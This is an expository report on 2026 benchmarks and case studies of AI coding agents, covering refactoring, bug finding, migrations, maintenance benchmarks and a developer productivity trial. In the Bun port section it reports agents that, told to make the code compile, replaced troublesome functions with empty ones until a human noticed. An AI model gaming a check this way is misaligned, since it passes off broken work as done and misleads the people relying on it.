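The scoring may also be stricter. Some benchmarks count an answer only if it meets every criterion on a list. An agent with a 93% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 93% of tasks that have one criterion, but only 42% of tasks that have 12, if the chances are independent ($0.93^{12}$).

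A fair comparison between bug fixing and other work would use the same code, difficulty and scoring for both. Few benchmarks come close to this.

### Explaining and reorganising code

*SWE Atlas* has 124 questions about how a codebase behaves, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks. Scale AI, which also built SWE-bench Pro, completed the set in May 2026 (Siegel, 2026, *SWE Atlas is Complete*).

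One question in *SWE Atlas* concerns k6, a program that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic. A user notices that k6 reports a connection time of exactly zero for every request after the first, and suspects a fault in the measurements. The agent has to run the program, trace the code and explain that later requests reuse the first connection. The user also describes several other oddities, including timings that all read zero on a Windows machine because of a limitation of its clock. A language model checks the answer against a list of required facts, 12.3 per question on average, and *SWE Atlas* counts the answer only if it contains all of them. The best score was about 30% at launch. It later rose to 45.4% on the 2026 leaderboard, achieved by GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness.

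In one refactoring task from *SWE Atlas*, the agent must move the code that deletes a customer's web domain out of a long file and into its own function, without changing what the code does. The patch must pass the tests and meet a list of criteria. Here, the old file must call the new function, the deletion must use the same settings as before, and the patch must remove four imports that are no longer needed. Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 48.6%, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 54.8%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

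Nearly all the difference between strong and weak models came from the criteria. When all the models used the same simple harness, they passed the tests on 65–75% of the tasks, but the share of tasks on which they met every required criterion ranged from under 35% to 55%. A common mistake was to copy code into a new shared module without removing the original, leaving two versions to maintain. Tests can't detect this because both versions work.

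Claude Opus 4.8 solved roughly 88% of SWE-bench Verified but only 46.7% of these refactoring tasks. The gap is much smaller when the comparison is with SWE-bench Pro, because its projects are similar to those in the refactoring tasks and its changes are closer in size. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 52% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, 35.6% of the refactoring tasks and 33.3% of the codebase questions. Even this comparison is not quite like for like, because the refactoring tasks require about twice as many changed lines.

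These tasks state what to reorganise, and agents made slower progress when they had to decide that for themselves. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol improve five open-source projects, guided by a commercial tool that rates how easy code is to maintain from 1 to 10. The agent kept a change only if the project's tests passed and the rating rose. After 99 hours and $1,500, four of the five projects had gained half a point or less. The fifth rose from 3.9 to 5.6, still below where the others had started. The tool's developer had reported raising a larger project from 5.6 to 10 for about $4,000, but with instructions and checks built for that project.

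### Bugs that nobody has reported

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Its benchmark, Active-SWE, has 1,663 tasks from 87 projects in eight programming languages. The tasks use bugs that developers later reported and fixed, but the agent never sees the report. Instead, it gets a list of files to review and a description of the types of bug to look for. In one task, the agent had to notice that the code lacked a branch for handling quarters and add one. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the tests from the original fix.

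On the main set of 400 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 20.0%. The researchers also gave three models a smaller set of tasks both with and without the bug report:

| Model | With the report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 17% |

The third model's success rate fell from 57% to 22% when it had to find the fault itself. All three models solved less than half as many tasks in that condition. The code and the tests were the same in both conditions, so the size of the bugs can't explain the drop.

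Some of the drop may come from the agent not knowing what the program should do, rather than from a lack of skill at finding faults. A bug report provides that information as well as indicating where to look. Nothing in `rental_days` shows that the shop charges for both the first and last day, so even a careful reviewer could read the function and see nothing wrong.

An agent also gets no credit for finding a bug other than the one on record. Human experts who checked GPT-5.5's fixes counted an average of three real bugs per task, but only about one in ten was the bug on record. An agent reviewing the hire shop's code might prevent a crash on blank dates but score zero because it missed the undercharging. Li and colleagues therefore had each model write a test for every bug it believed it had fixed. A valid test had to fail on the old code, pass on the new code and, in another language model's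 judgement, reproduce a real bug. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid tests for all of these bugs in 75% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%.

The benchmark makes the work easier than it would be in practice by giving the agent only the files that the original fix changed, which shows roughly where the bug is. On a sample of tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 15% when given only those files, 10% when 20 other files were added, and 2.5% when asked to review the whole project.

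Splitting up the work recovered some of the loss. In two small projects with ten recorded bugs each, GLM-5.2 fixed none when it reviewed everything in one run. When it went through each project two files at a time, it fixed two bugs in the first project and one in the other. A user can do this without a better model but has to pay for many more runs.

### Work that needs outside knowledge

Ordinary bug-fixing tasks usually contain most of what the agent needs in the issue and the repository. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, collected 500 tasks from 246 projects that need more than this:

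| Kind of task | Tasks | Default instructions | Instructions that encourage web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an issue that depends on another project | 200 | 46.2% | 55.2% |
| Fix scientific or engineering software | 72 | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Adapt a project to a new version of a library | 178 | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| Build a project from a written description | 50 | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 48.5% | 56.7% |

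These scores are for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, in the Codex harness. Its average of 56.65% is the best that Chen and colleagues report. For the first three kinds of task, they count a patch only if it passes every test. For building a project, they report the average share of tests passed, which makes the work look more complete than it is. Only 2 of the 50 projects passed all their tests.

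In one task, the agent has to extend a weather-data downloader to fetch upper-air readings from all stations at once, which the data provider's server had recently started to support. The server's code is in a different project. An agent with web access searched for that code but found only a help page, which said the service could be queried with "just a timestamp". The agent took this literally and left out the station name. Its patch implemented part of the feature but failed the tests because the server's code handled special cases that the help page didn't mention.

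Web access could also mislead agents. In another task, an agent assumed that a project used a much newer version of Django than the one installed. It then applied a pattern from the newer version, which broke the project's tests.

DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 46.1% on BeyondSWE without web searches and 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified. But the reference solutions in BeyondSWE change 10.9 files on average, compared with 1.3 in SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, where the changes are also long, GPT-5.4 scored 56%, not far above its 48.5% on BeyondSWE with the default instructions. The size of the changes may therefore explain much of the apparent loss of skill outside bug fixing.

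GPT-5.4 also seems to have failed some tasks because it lacked information or didn't look for it. When told to use web searches, it made about 2.8 times as many and solved 44 of the 72 scientific and engineering tasks, up from 30, so it evidently had the programming skill for the extra tasks. Copying is unlikely to explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues blocked the pages that contained the original fixes.

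*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on scientific software, with 119 tasks from 98 projects in 20 fields. In one task, the agent has to reconcile two descriptions of the same crystal so that the physical energy stays the same. A program can describe a crystal in more than one way because its structure repeats in space. The agent can run some visible tests as it works, but only hidden tests decide whether it succeeds. The hidden tests use other sizes, orderings and boundary conditions, so a repair that fits only the visible example fails.

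Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had the best score, 47.9%, compared with 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It averaged 96.6% on the visible tests, so its work would usually have looked finished from its own checks. It averaged 75.1% on the hidden tests, so many of the failed patches did much of what was required.

Xu and colleagues sorted the tasks into three kinds. The first starts from a known bug, much like SWE-bench. The second starts from an unexplained scientific result, and the agent has to work out the cause. The third requires connecting several parts of a program. Claude Opus 5 solved 38% of the known bugs and 65% of the unexplained results, and all seven other systems tested showed the same pattern. If agents were failing mainly because the work was unlike bug fixing, they should have done best on the known bugs. The hidden tests and vaguer problem descriptions are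 therefore a likelier explanation for the low scores than the kind of work.

Extra scientific guidance didn't reliably help. On 91 tasks that were still solvable without the guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without it. The weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without it. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. But in some of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to rely on the supplied explanation instead of testing it.

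### Office work as training for software

Scores on different kinds of software work have tended to rise together. On a sample of 30 refactoring tasks from SWE Atlas, Anthropic's Opus models went from under 20% to 45% in eight months, and they also improved greatly on SWE-bench Pro. But the newer models may have been trained directly on refactoring, so their gains there need not have come from bug fixing. Researchers can check whether skills carry over by training a model on one kind of work and testing it on another.

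*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, August 2026) reports that a model improved at software engineering after training on office tasks. Researchers at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. They first trained it on 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of a task's requirements that the model met.

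| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks that use many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, and must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A net gain of about 42 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance in the test itself.

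Training also changed how the model worked. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its SWE-bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and spent less time rereading material it had already seen. Its patches added an average of 112 lines instead of 416. In one task, the agent had to replace part of a chat program's interface. The original model checked that the new functions existed but left other files calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls, updated them and ran a check. An agent would need the same habit to rename `charge` safely at the hire shop, and could plausibly learn it by reconciling figures across several spreadsheets.

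Ritchie and colleagues think the training taught the model to keep track of goals and check its results over long tasks, but their experiment can't confirm this. They trained one model once, so another run might give a larger or smaller gain. They didn't test which features of the office tasks mattered, or compare training on office tasks with the same amount of training on software. The model may also have picked up general working habits from Kimi K2.6. The result shows that a model's score on software tasks can rise without further training on programming.

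### Refactoring practice and bug fixing

In October 2026, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether skill at one kind of programming transfers to another. Their model has 92 billion parameters and serves more than 100,000 developers at a large technology company. They built a program that generates refactoring exercises from 306 Python projects. An ordinary programming tool makes each change to produce a reference solution, and tests check that the change happened and that everything else still works. Renaming functions, classes and other items made up 96.4% of the exercises. The team then trained the model on 4,572 successful solutions by GLM 5.3, a stronger model. These solutions contained about 0.5% as much text as the model's previous coding data.

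| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench (refactoring in Python) | 43.0% | 61.0% | 18.0 |
| SWE-Bench ProMax (large refactorings in seven languages) | 51.2% | 58.2% | 7.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 67.0% | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49.0% | 50.2% | 1.2 |

Each figure is an average over three runs. The gain on bug fixing is much smaller than the gain on refactoring. In this harness, only the improvement on RefactorBench was statistically significant. But the researchers ran both bug-fixing tests with four harnesses, including this one, and the trained model scored higher every time, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. Its largest gain on SWE-bench Verified was also clearly significant.

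Practising renames probably helps with bug fixing because the agent learns to find every place that uses a piece of code and change them all without breaking anything. Building a project from scratch needs less of this skill, and on that task the trained model gained 2 to 3 points with two harnesses but lost about 3 with the other two.

The gains carried over to some types of refactoring but not others. The model's success rate rose from 0% to 75% on grouping several inputs to a function into one object, which it had never practised. It failed every task that involved splitting a class in two, both before and after training. Splitting a class requires deciding which parts belong in the new one, and Ebrahimi and colleagues had found no automatic way to check that decision, so they couldn't generate exercises for it.

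The study has no control in which the model trains on the same number of GLM 5.3's solutions to another kind of programming task. GLM 5.3 scores 95.4% on SWE-bench Verified, far more than the model that learned from it, so that training might have improved bug fixing just as much. The experiment therefore shows that the extra data helped, but not that refactoring was the reason. It also covers only one model.

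### When practice at bug fixing makes testing worse

The December 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction, comparing four models that had all started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Other research groups had trained three of them only on fixing issues. Zhu and colleagues trained the fourth on a mixture that also included writing tests, building libraries and adding features to projects that AI had generated from scratch.

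| Training | Examples | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench) | Building libraries (Commit-0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| SWE-Gym, issues only | 491 | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym, issues only | 3,300 | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith, issues only | 5,000 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| Mixture | 704 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

Two of the models trained only on issues became much better at fixing bugs but lost about two-thirds of their ability to write tests that reproduce them, even though both skills require working out what is going wrong. Training only on issues doesn't always have this effect, since SWE-smith's model improved at both. Training on a mixture of tasks produced the best scores on testing and library building with relatively few examples, although two of the issue-only models were better at fixing issues.

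A further experiment on the smaller 7B version of the model suggests that practice at other work can also help with bug fixing itself:

| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 213 of fixing issues | 11.0% |
| The same, plus 280 of adding features | 11.0% |
| The same, plus 183 of writing tests and 28 of building libraries | 17.0% |

More data alone is unlikely to explain the gain from the last step, which also added new kinds of work. The 280 feature examples had added even more data without any benefit. Learning to write a test that exposes a bug may have taught the model to reproduce a fault before trying to repair it.

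These comparisons are also imperfect because the four larger models learned from different numbers of examples, produced in different ways, and Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary. The models were also weak by 2026 standards. Before the extra training, the 32B model fixed only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and its test-writing score of 9.4% left little room to measure a decline. Leading companies train much stronger models on far broader data, which probably makes such a large loss less likely.

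## Building and maintaining whole programs

In 2026, AI agents wrote a working C compiler, translated a half-million-line program into another programming language, and rebuilt existing tools without seeing their source code. By their developers' estimates, some of this work would have taken engineers months or years. In all three cases, the agents could easily check their work against something known to be right. Some of the same models did much worse on maintenance benchmarks, where an agent has to keep changing a program and usually has no such reference.

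### A C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the language C. Over two weeks, without internet access, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

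Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, specified some of the design and left the programming to the agents. Most of the human effort went into tests and other feedback. This feedback mattered most when the agents tried to compile Linux. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting build worked, the bug was not in those files. If it failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC until it found the one responsible. This let each agent work on a different bug.

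The compiler still has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it generates for that stage takes up over 60 KB and the limit is 32 KB. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. Carlini considers the compiler's source code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has developed several widely used compilers, reviewed it and compared it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team.

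### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects a lot of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Bun's creator estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that moving it to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

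Agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000. The change added just over a million lines. Anthropic, which makes the model, also owns Bun and employs Sumner.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and had it write a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. Another agent then applied their corrections.

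None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents worked through them at once. The agents then turned to Bun's own tests, which were written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and so could test the Rust program as easily as the Zig one. The tests made nearly 1.4 million checks on one platform. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

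Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days. At one point, agents told to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. The code then compiled, so a person had to notice the problem and change the instructions.

The port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, and Bun's developers have since fixed them all. One came from a line that both checked a result and added a file to a list. In Zig, the checking instruction runs in every version of a program. The agents replaced it with a similar-looking Rust instruction that is removed from the version users receive, along with any work done inside it, so the file was never added to the list in that version.

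By July, Bun's team had also found that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting the installed program.

Rewriting a working program in another language is not yet routine for agents. The best score in October on Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of this task, was 69.8%.

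### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

Bun's agents had the original code to translate, but in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. The agent can read the documentation and run the original on any input, and it has some example tests and a tool that scores its work against them. The new program must give exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. The agent has no internet access, and the original program is absent during scoring so that the new one can't call it.

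One of the 25 target programs is gotree, which handles evolutionary trees and has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and passed more than 99% of the tests on another four. They never passed that many on the remaining four, which included ruff, a tool for checking and formatting Python code. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark came out. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

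The target programs are open source, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found no sign of it for several programs that the agents rebuilt, but did find signs of it for some that they failed to rebuild. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

The three cases differ greatly in size and in how much people contributed:

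| | C compiler | Bun | gotree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, early version | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Size | 100,000 lines | 1 million lines added | 16,000 lines in the original |
| Time | 2 weeks | 11 days | 14 hours |
| Cost | $20,000 | $165,000 | $251 |
| Human role | Designed the tests and feedback | Planned and monitored the work | None during the run |
| Means of checking | Test suites and GCC | Test suite and original code | Example tests and original program |

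### Why mistakes stop being fatal

By March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had offered an explanation for results like these. On some tasks, an agent can write a good set of tests and then keep improving its program until the tests pass. The agent may still get confused or make bad decisions, but the tests show that something is wrong, and it can then correct the mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a project has 200 steps and an agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. Whenever a check catches an error, the agent repeats the step. If $e$ is the error rate and $c$ is the share of errors caught, the chance that a step ends up wrong is

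$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

The chance of finishing the whole project correctly then depends heavily on the check:

| Errors caught | All 200 steps correct |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 13% |
| 95% | 82% |

The agent is equally error-prone in all three rows. A better check makes the difference between almost certain failure and likely success.

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three classes by how easy they are to check. The examples here are from the hire shop:

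| Class of task | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent can easily check its own work | Rewrite the price calculator so that it gives the same charges as the old one |
| Others can easily check the result, but the agent can't | Fix a bug when the tests are hidden |
| The result is hard for anyone to check | Choose a design that will still suit the shop in five years |

He thinks performance drops far more when agents lose the ability to check their own work than when the result also becomes hard for others to check. AI companies can use reinforcement learning on tasks where either the agent or others can easily check the result. But an agent can turn extra hours of computing into steady progress only when it can check its own work.

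Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times longer. He had expected a factor of about four. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so a factor of 20 would give 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own range was from a month to several years. He limited this estimate to tasks that need few new ideas, and assumed that the agent's budget was about what it would cost to pay a person for the same work.

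MirrorCode's results are closer to the lower end of this range. Agents could rebuild gotree, which would take a person weeks, but failed on the most complex programs, which would take months.

The estimate is also only for a 50% success rate. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, the horizon on these tasks would be years to decades at a 50% success rate, but probably only hours or days at 90%.

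### Code quality and judgement

Greenblatt gave agents two programming projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the programs matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. He hasn't said what the projects were, so these estimates are hard to assess.

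The code quality was low, but he later found methods that would probably have made most of it acceptable. The agents also set poor priorities, stopped before trying difficult improvements and needed reminders to tidy their code. On easily checked projects, they could make up for this by continuing to work. When he had agents automate research projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The agents made questionable choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. He thinks judgement is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities.

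Senior SWE-Bench also suggests that writing working code and exercising good judgement are partly separate skills. It scores agents on whether their solutions work and whether they are well designed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of the tasks, but only 15.9% also met the design standard. Claude Fable 5 produced fewer working solutions (46.5%) but more that met both standards (29.1%).

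Poor design can ruin a new program even if its parts work. Willison (2026) describes how Lalit Maganti used Claude Code to build tools for the database SQLite. Refactoring took so little effort that Maganti kept putting off important design decisions, and the code became confusing. Maganti threw the first version away and took a much larger part in designing the second.

Greenblatt's results led him to nearly double his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Agents had progressed faster than he expected, and he thought that once they could recover from most mistakes, each further doubling of the time horizon would come more easily. He didn't raise the probability further partly because most AI research isn't easy to check. Experiments can be expensive, and someone has to judge which ones are worth running.

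### Extending the same program again and again

The programmer James Shore, quoted by Willison, points out that a team that doubles its output will also double its maintenance costs unless each piece of code becomes cheaper to maintain. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' code holds up by having agents build programs from scratch and extend them several times.

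The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python code. Later stages add other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that designs the first version only for Python has to redo much of it to support the other languages. Each stage starts a new session, so the agent has to work from the code it has already written. The instructions describe what the program should do but not how to organise it, and the agent never sees the tests.

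No agent completed any problem without a mistake. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because the tests include unusual cases and everything required at earlier stages. GPT-5.5 met the main requirements of 66.8% of the stages. But across all the models, agents met the main requirements of 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end.

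The code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measured "structural erosion", the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. They first gave each function a weight:

$$\text{weight}=\text{complexity}\times\sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each decision in the function. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and four functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 5 each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 25 each, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

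| | Agents' programs | 473 human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Lines that are repetitive or needlessly long | 44% | 19% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also rose about five times as much per stage in agents' programs as between sampled versions of the human repositories. The rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a stage can add a major feature to a small, new program, while the human repositories were often large and established.

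Telling the agents to avoid specific bad habits made their initial code cleaner. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages passed in full also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the code still deteriorated at about the same rate.

### Fixes and upgrades that depend on earlier ones

In ordinary bug-fixing benchmarks, every task starts with a clean copy of the project. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) links 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of fixes to overlapping code. It tested seven models under two conditions. The agent started each task with either the correct versions of all earlier fixes or the code left by its own earlier attempts.

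Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier fixes were correct and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. Every model did worse with its own fixes. Letting agents keep their memory of the earlier tasks raised the overall rate only to 36.9%.

Some agents had changed too much. In one chain, the correct fix affected four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later task involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. Others had changed too little, including one that edited only the two files named in a bug report, although the original fix had also reorganised three more that later work depended on. That reorganisation wasn't requested in the bug report, so a few such failures may have occurred because later tests depend on the original developers' choices.

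Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started from correct earlier fixes, and in 17.0% when they built on their own fixes. The small difference suggests that when agents got the earlier fixes right, they did nearly as well on the later ones, and that most of the loss came from chains in which an earlier fix had already failed without the agent finding out.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) uses larger steps. An agent takes a Python package through a series of releases, starting each upgrade from the code it produced in the previous one. The benchmark covers nine packages, with 155 upgrades and 1,660 requirements in total. On average, agents passed 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 60.8%, but for every four new tests it passed, it broke roughly one that had passed before.

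For these figures, each model had one chance to fix errors that stopped the program or its tests from running. Without that chance, Claude Opus 4.7 broke about one working test for every two it newly passed, so reporting an obvious failure once prevented much of the damage.

### Bugs in an agent's own changes

Some bugs cause no failure until long after the change that introduced them. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 popular projects. In each pair, the first pull request made a change, and the second, typically about three months later, fixed a bug that the first had introduced. The researchers gave agents only the first task and tested whether their patches both did what was asked and avoided the original bug.

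In one case, a contributor to the testing tool pytest changed how it recognises the folders where Python keeps a project's installed packages. The new method looked for a standard marker file. Conda, a popular package manager, didn't create that file, so pytest began running the installed packages' tests as if they were the user's own. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

On average, the 11 models completed the original task 60.7% of the time, but they both completed it and avoided the later bug only 14.8% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5% of cases. All 11 models missed one bug that needed only a one-line correction.

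The agents could usually fix these bugs once told about them. Five of the models fixed the bug 91.2% of the time when the researchers described it. Without the description, the same five completed the task and avoided the bug 19.9% of the time.

Asking agents to look for unstated problems helped to some extent:

| Model and instructions | Completed the task | Also avoided the later bug |
|---|---|---|
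| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to consider unstated cases | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to review its finished patch | 68.4% | 35.8% |

Claude Opus 5 avoided more of the later bugs after reviewing its work, but some of its corrections broke the original task. A failing test shows the agent what to fix, but a general instruction to look for problems can also lead it to change correct code.

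The researchers chose cases in which a human programmer had introduced the bug and the project had accepted the change. The people involved had therefore missed every bug, so these results don't show that agents are worse than people at foreseeing bugs.

### How well the explanation fits

If Greenblatt's argument is right, agents should do well at replacing existing software and badly at maintaining software when nothing reveals their mistakes. The results broadly fit this prediction, and differences between models can't explain them because the pattern appears within a single model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode but passed every test at only 8.2% of the stages in SlopCodeBench. It could run the original program on MirrorCode to check what the new one should do, but had only written instructions and a few examples on SlopCodeBench.

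The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so comparisons within a single benchmark are better evidence. In *SWE-Chain*, a single failure report greatly reduced the damage to working features. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, agents given only a description of the bug fixed most of what they had missed. Both results suggest that agents often can correct a mistake but don't know they have made one.

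Agents can still fail when their work is easy to check. Code size is easy to measure, but Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reduce its code for starting Linux from 60 KB to the 32 KB limit. MirrorCode gives agents the same means of checking their work on every program, and they still failed on ruff. Greenblatt's argument allows for some of this, since he expects agents to do worse when a task needs a clever idea or when they can't improve the program in small steps.

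An agent replacing existing software also has fewer decisions to make. Bun's agents kept the structure of the Zig version, and C compilers have a well-known design. Having a design to follow may have helped these projects succeed as much as easy checking did. MirrorCode agents had to choose their own structure, so their successes suggest that easy checking can be enough for some programs, unless the models remembered the originals.

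Measuring code quality does not solve the problem of upkeep either. A program can calculate erosion in seconds, so an agent could in principle keep it low, just as it gets tests to pass. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol try to raise a maintainability rating, most projects barely improved.

The C compiler is the hardest case for a simple version of the argument, because its agents could check their work very well and still struggled to maintain the code. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing features, then tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations and only partly succeeded. With the tests, agents could tell when a change had broken something, but the 100,000 lines of code were no easier to change.

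## Everyday work in companies

In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own work when they could use AI. By October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents were completing, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Workplace results like these cover parts of the work that benchmarks leave out, such as finding out what a colleague really wants. They are also harder to interpret, because people choose which work to give to AI and rarely do the same job both with and without it.

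### A trial with experienced developers

Earlier experiments had mostly found large gains. In one, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the models' training data. Other studies looked at real work but counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more done, for example by writing longer code.

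To avoid these problems, the researchers, who work at METR, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. In one issue, a function that splits text into sentences treated the second and third exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences.

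When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their total working time on each issue, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The effect of AI is the percentage change in that time:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}}-1$$

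| | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In the raw data, issues with AI allowed took 34% longer. They happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI even after weeks of using it. This is a reason to be wary of any estimate of time saved that is based on people's impressions.

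Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on issues they knew well. At the hire shop, the programmer who wrote `rental_days` could add the missing day faster than they could explain the problem to an agent.

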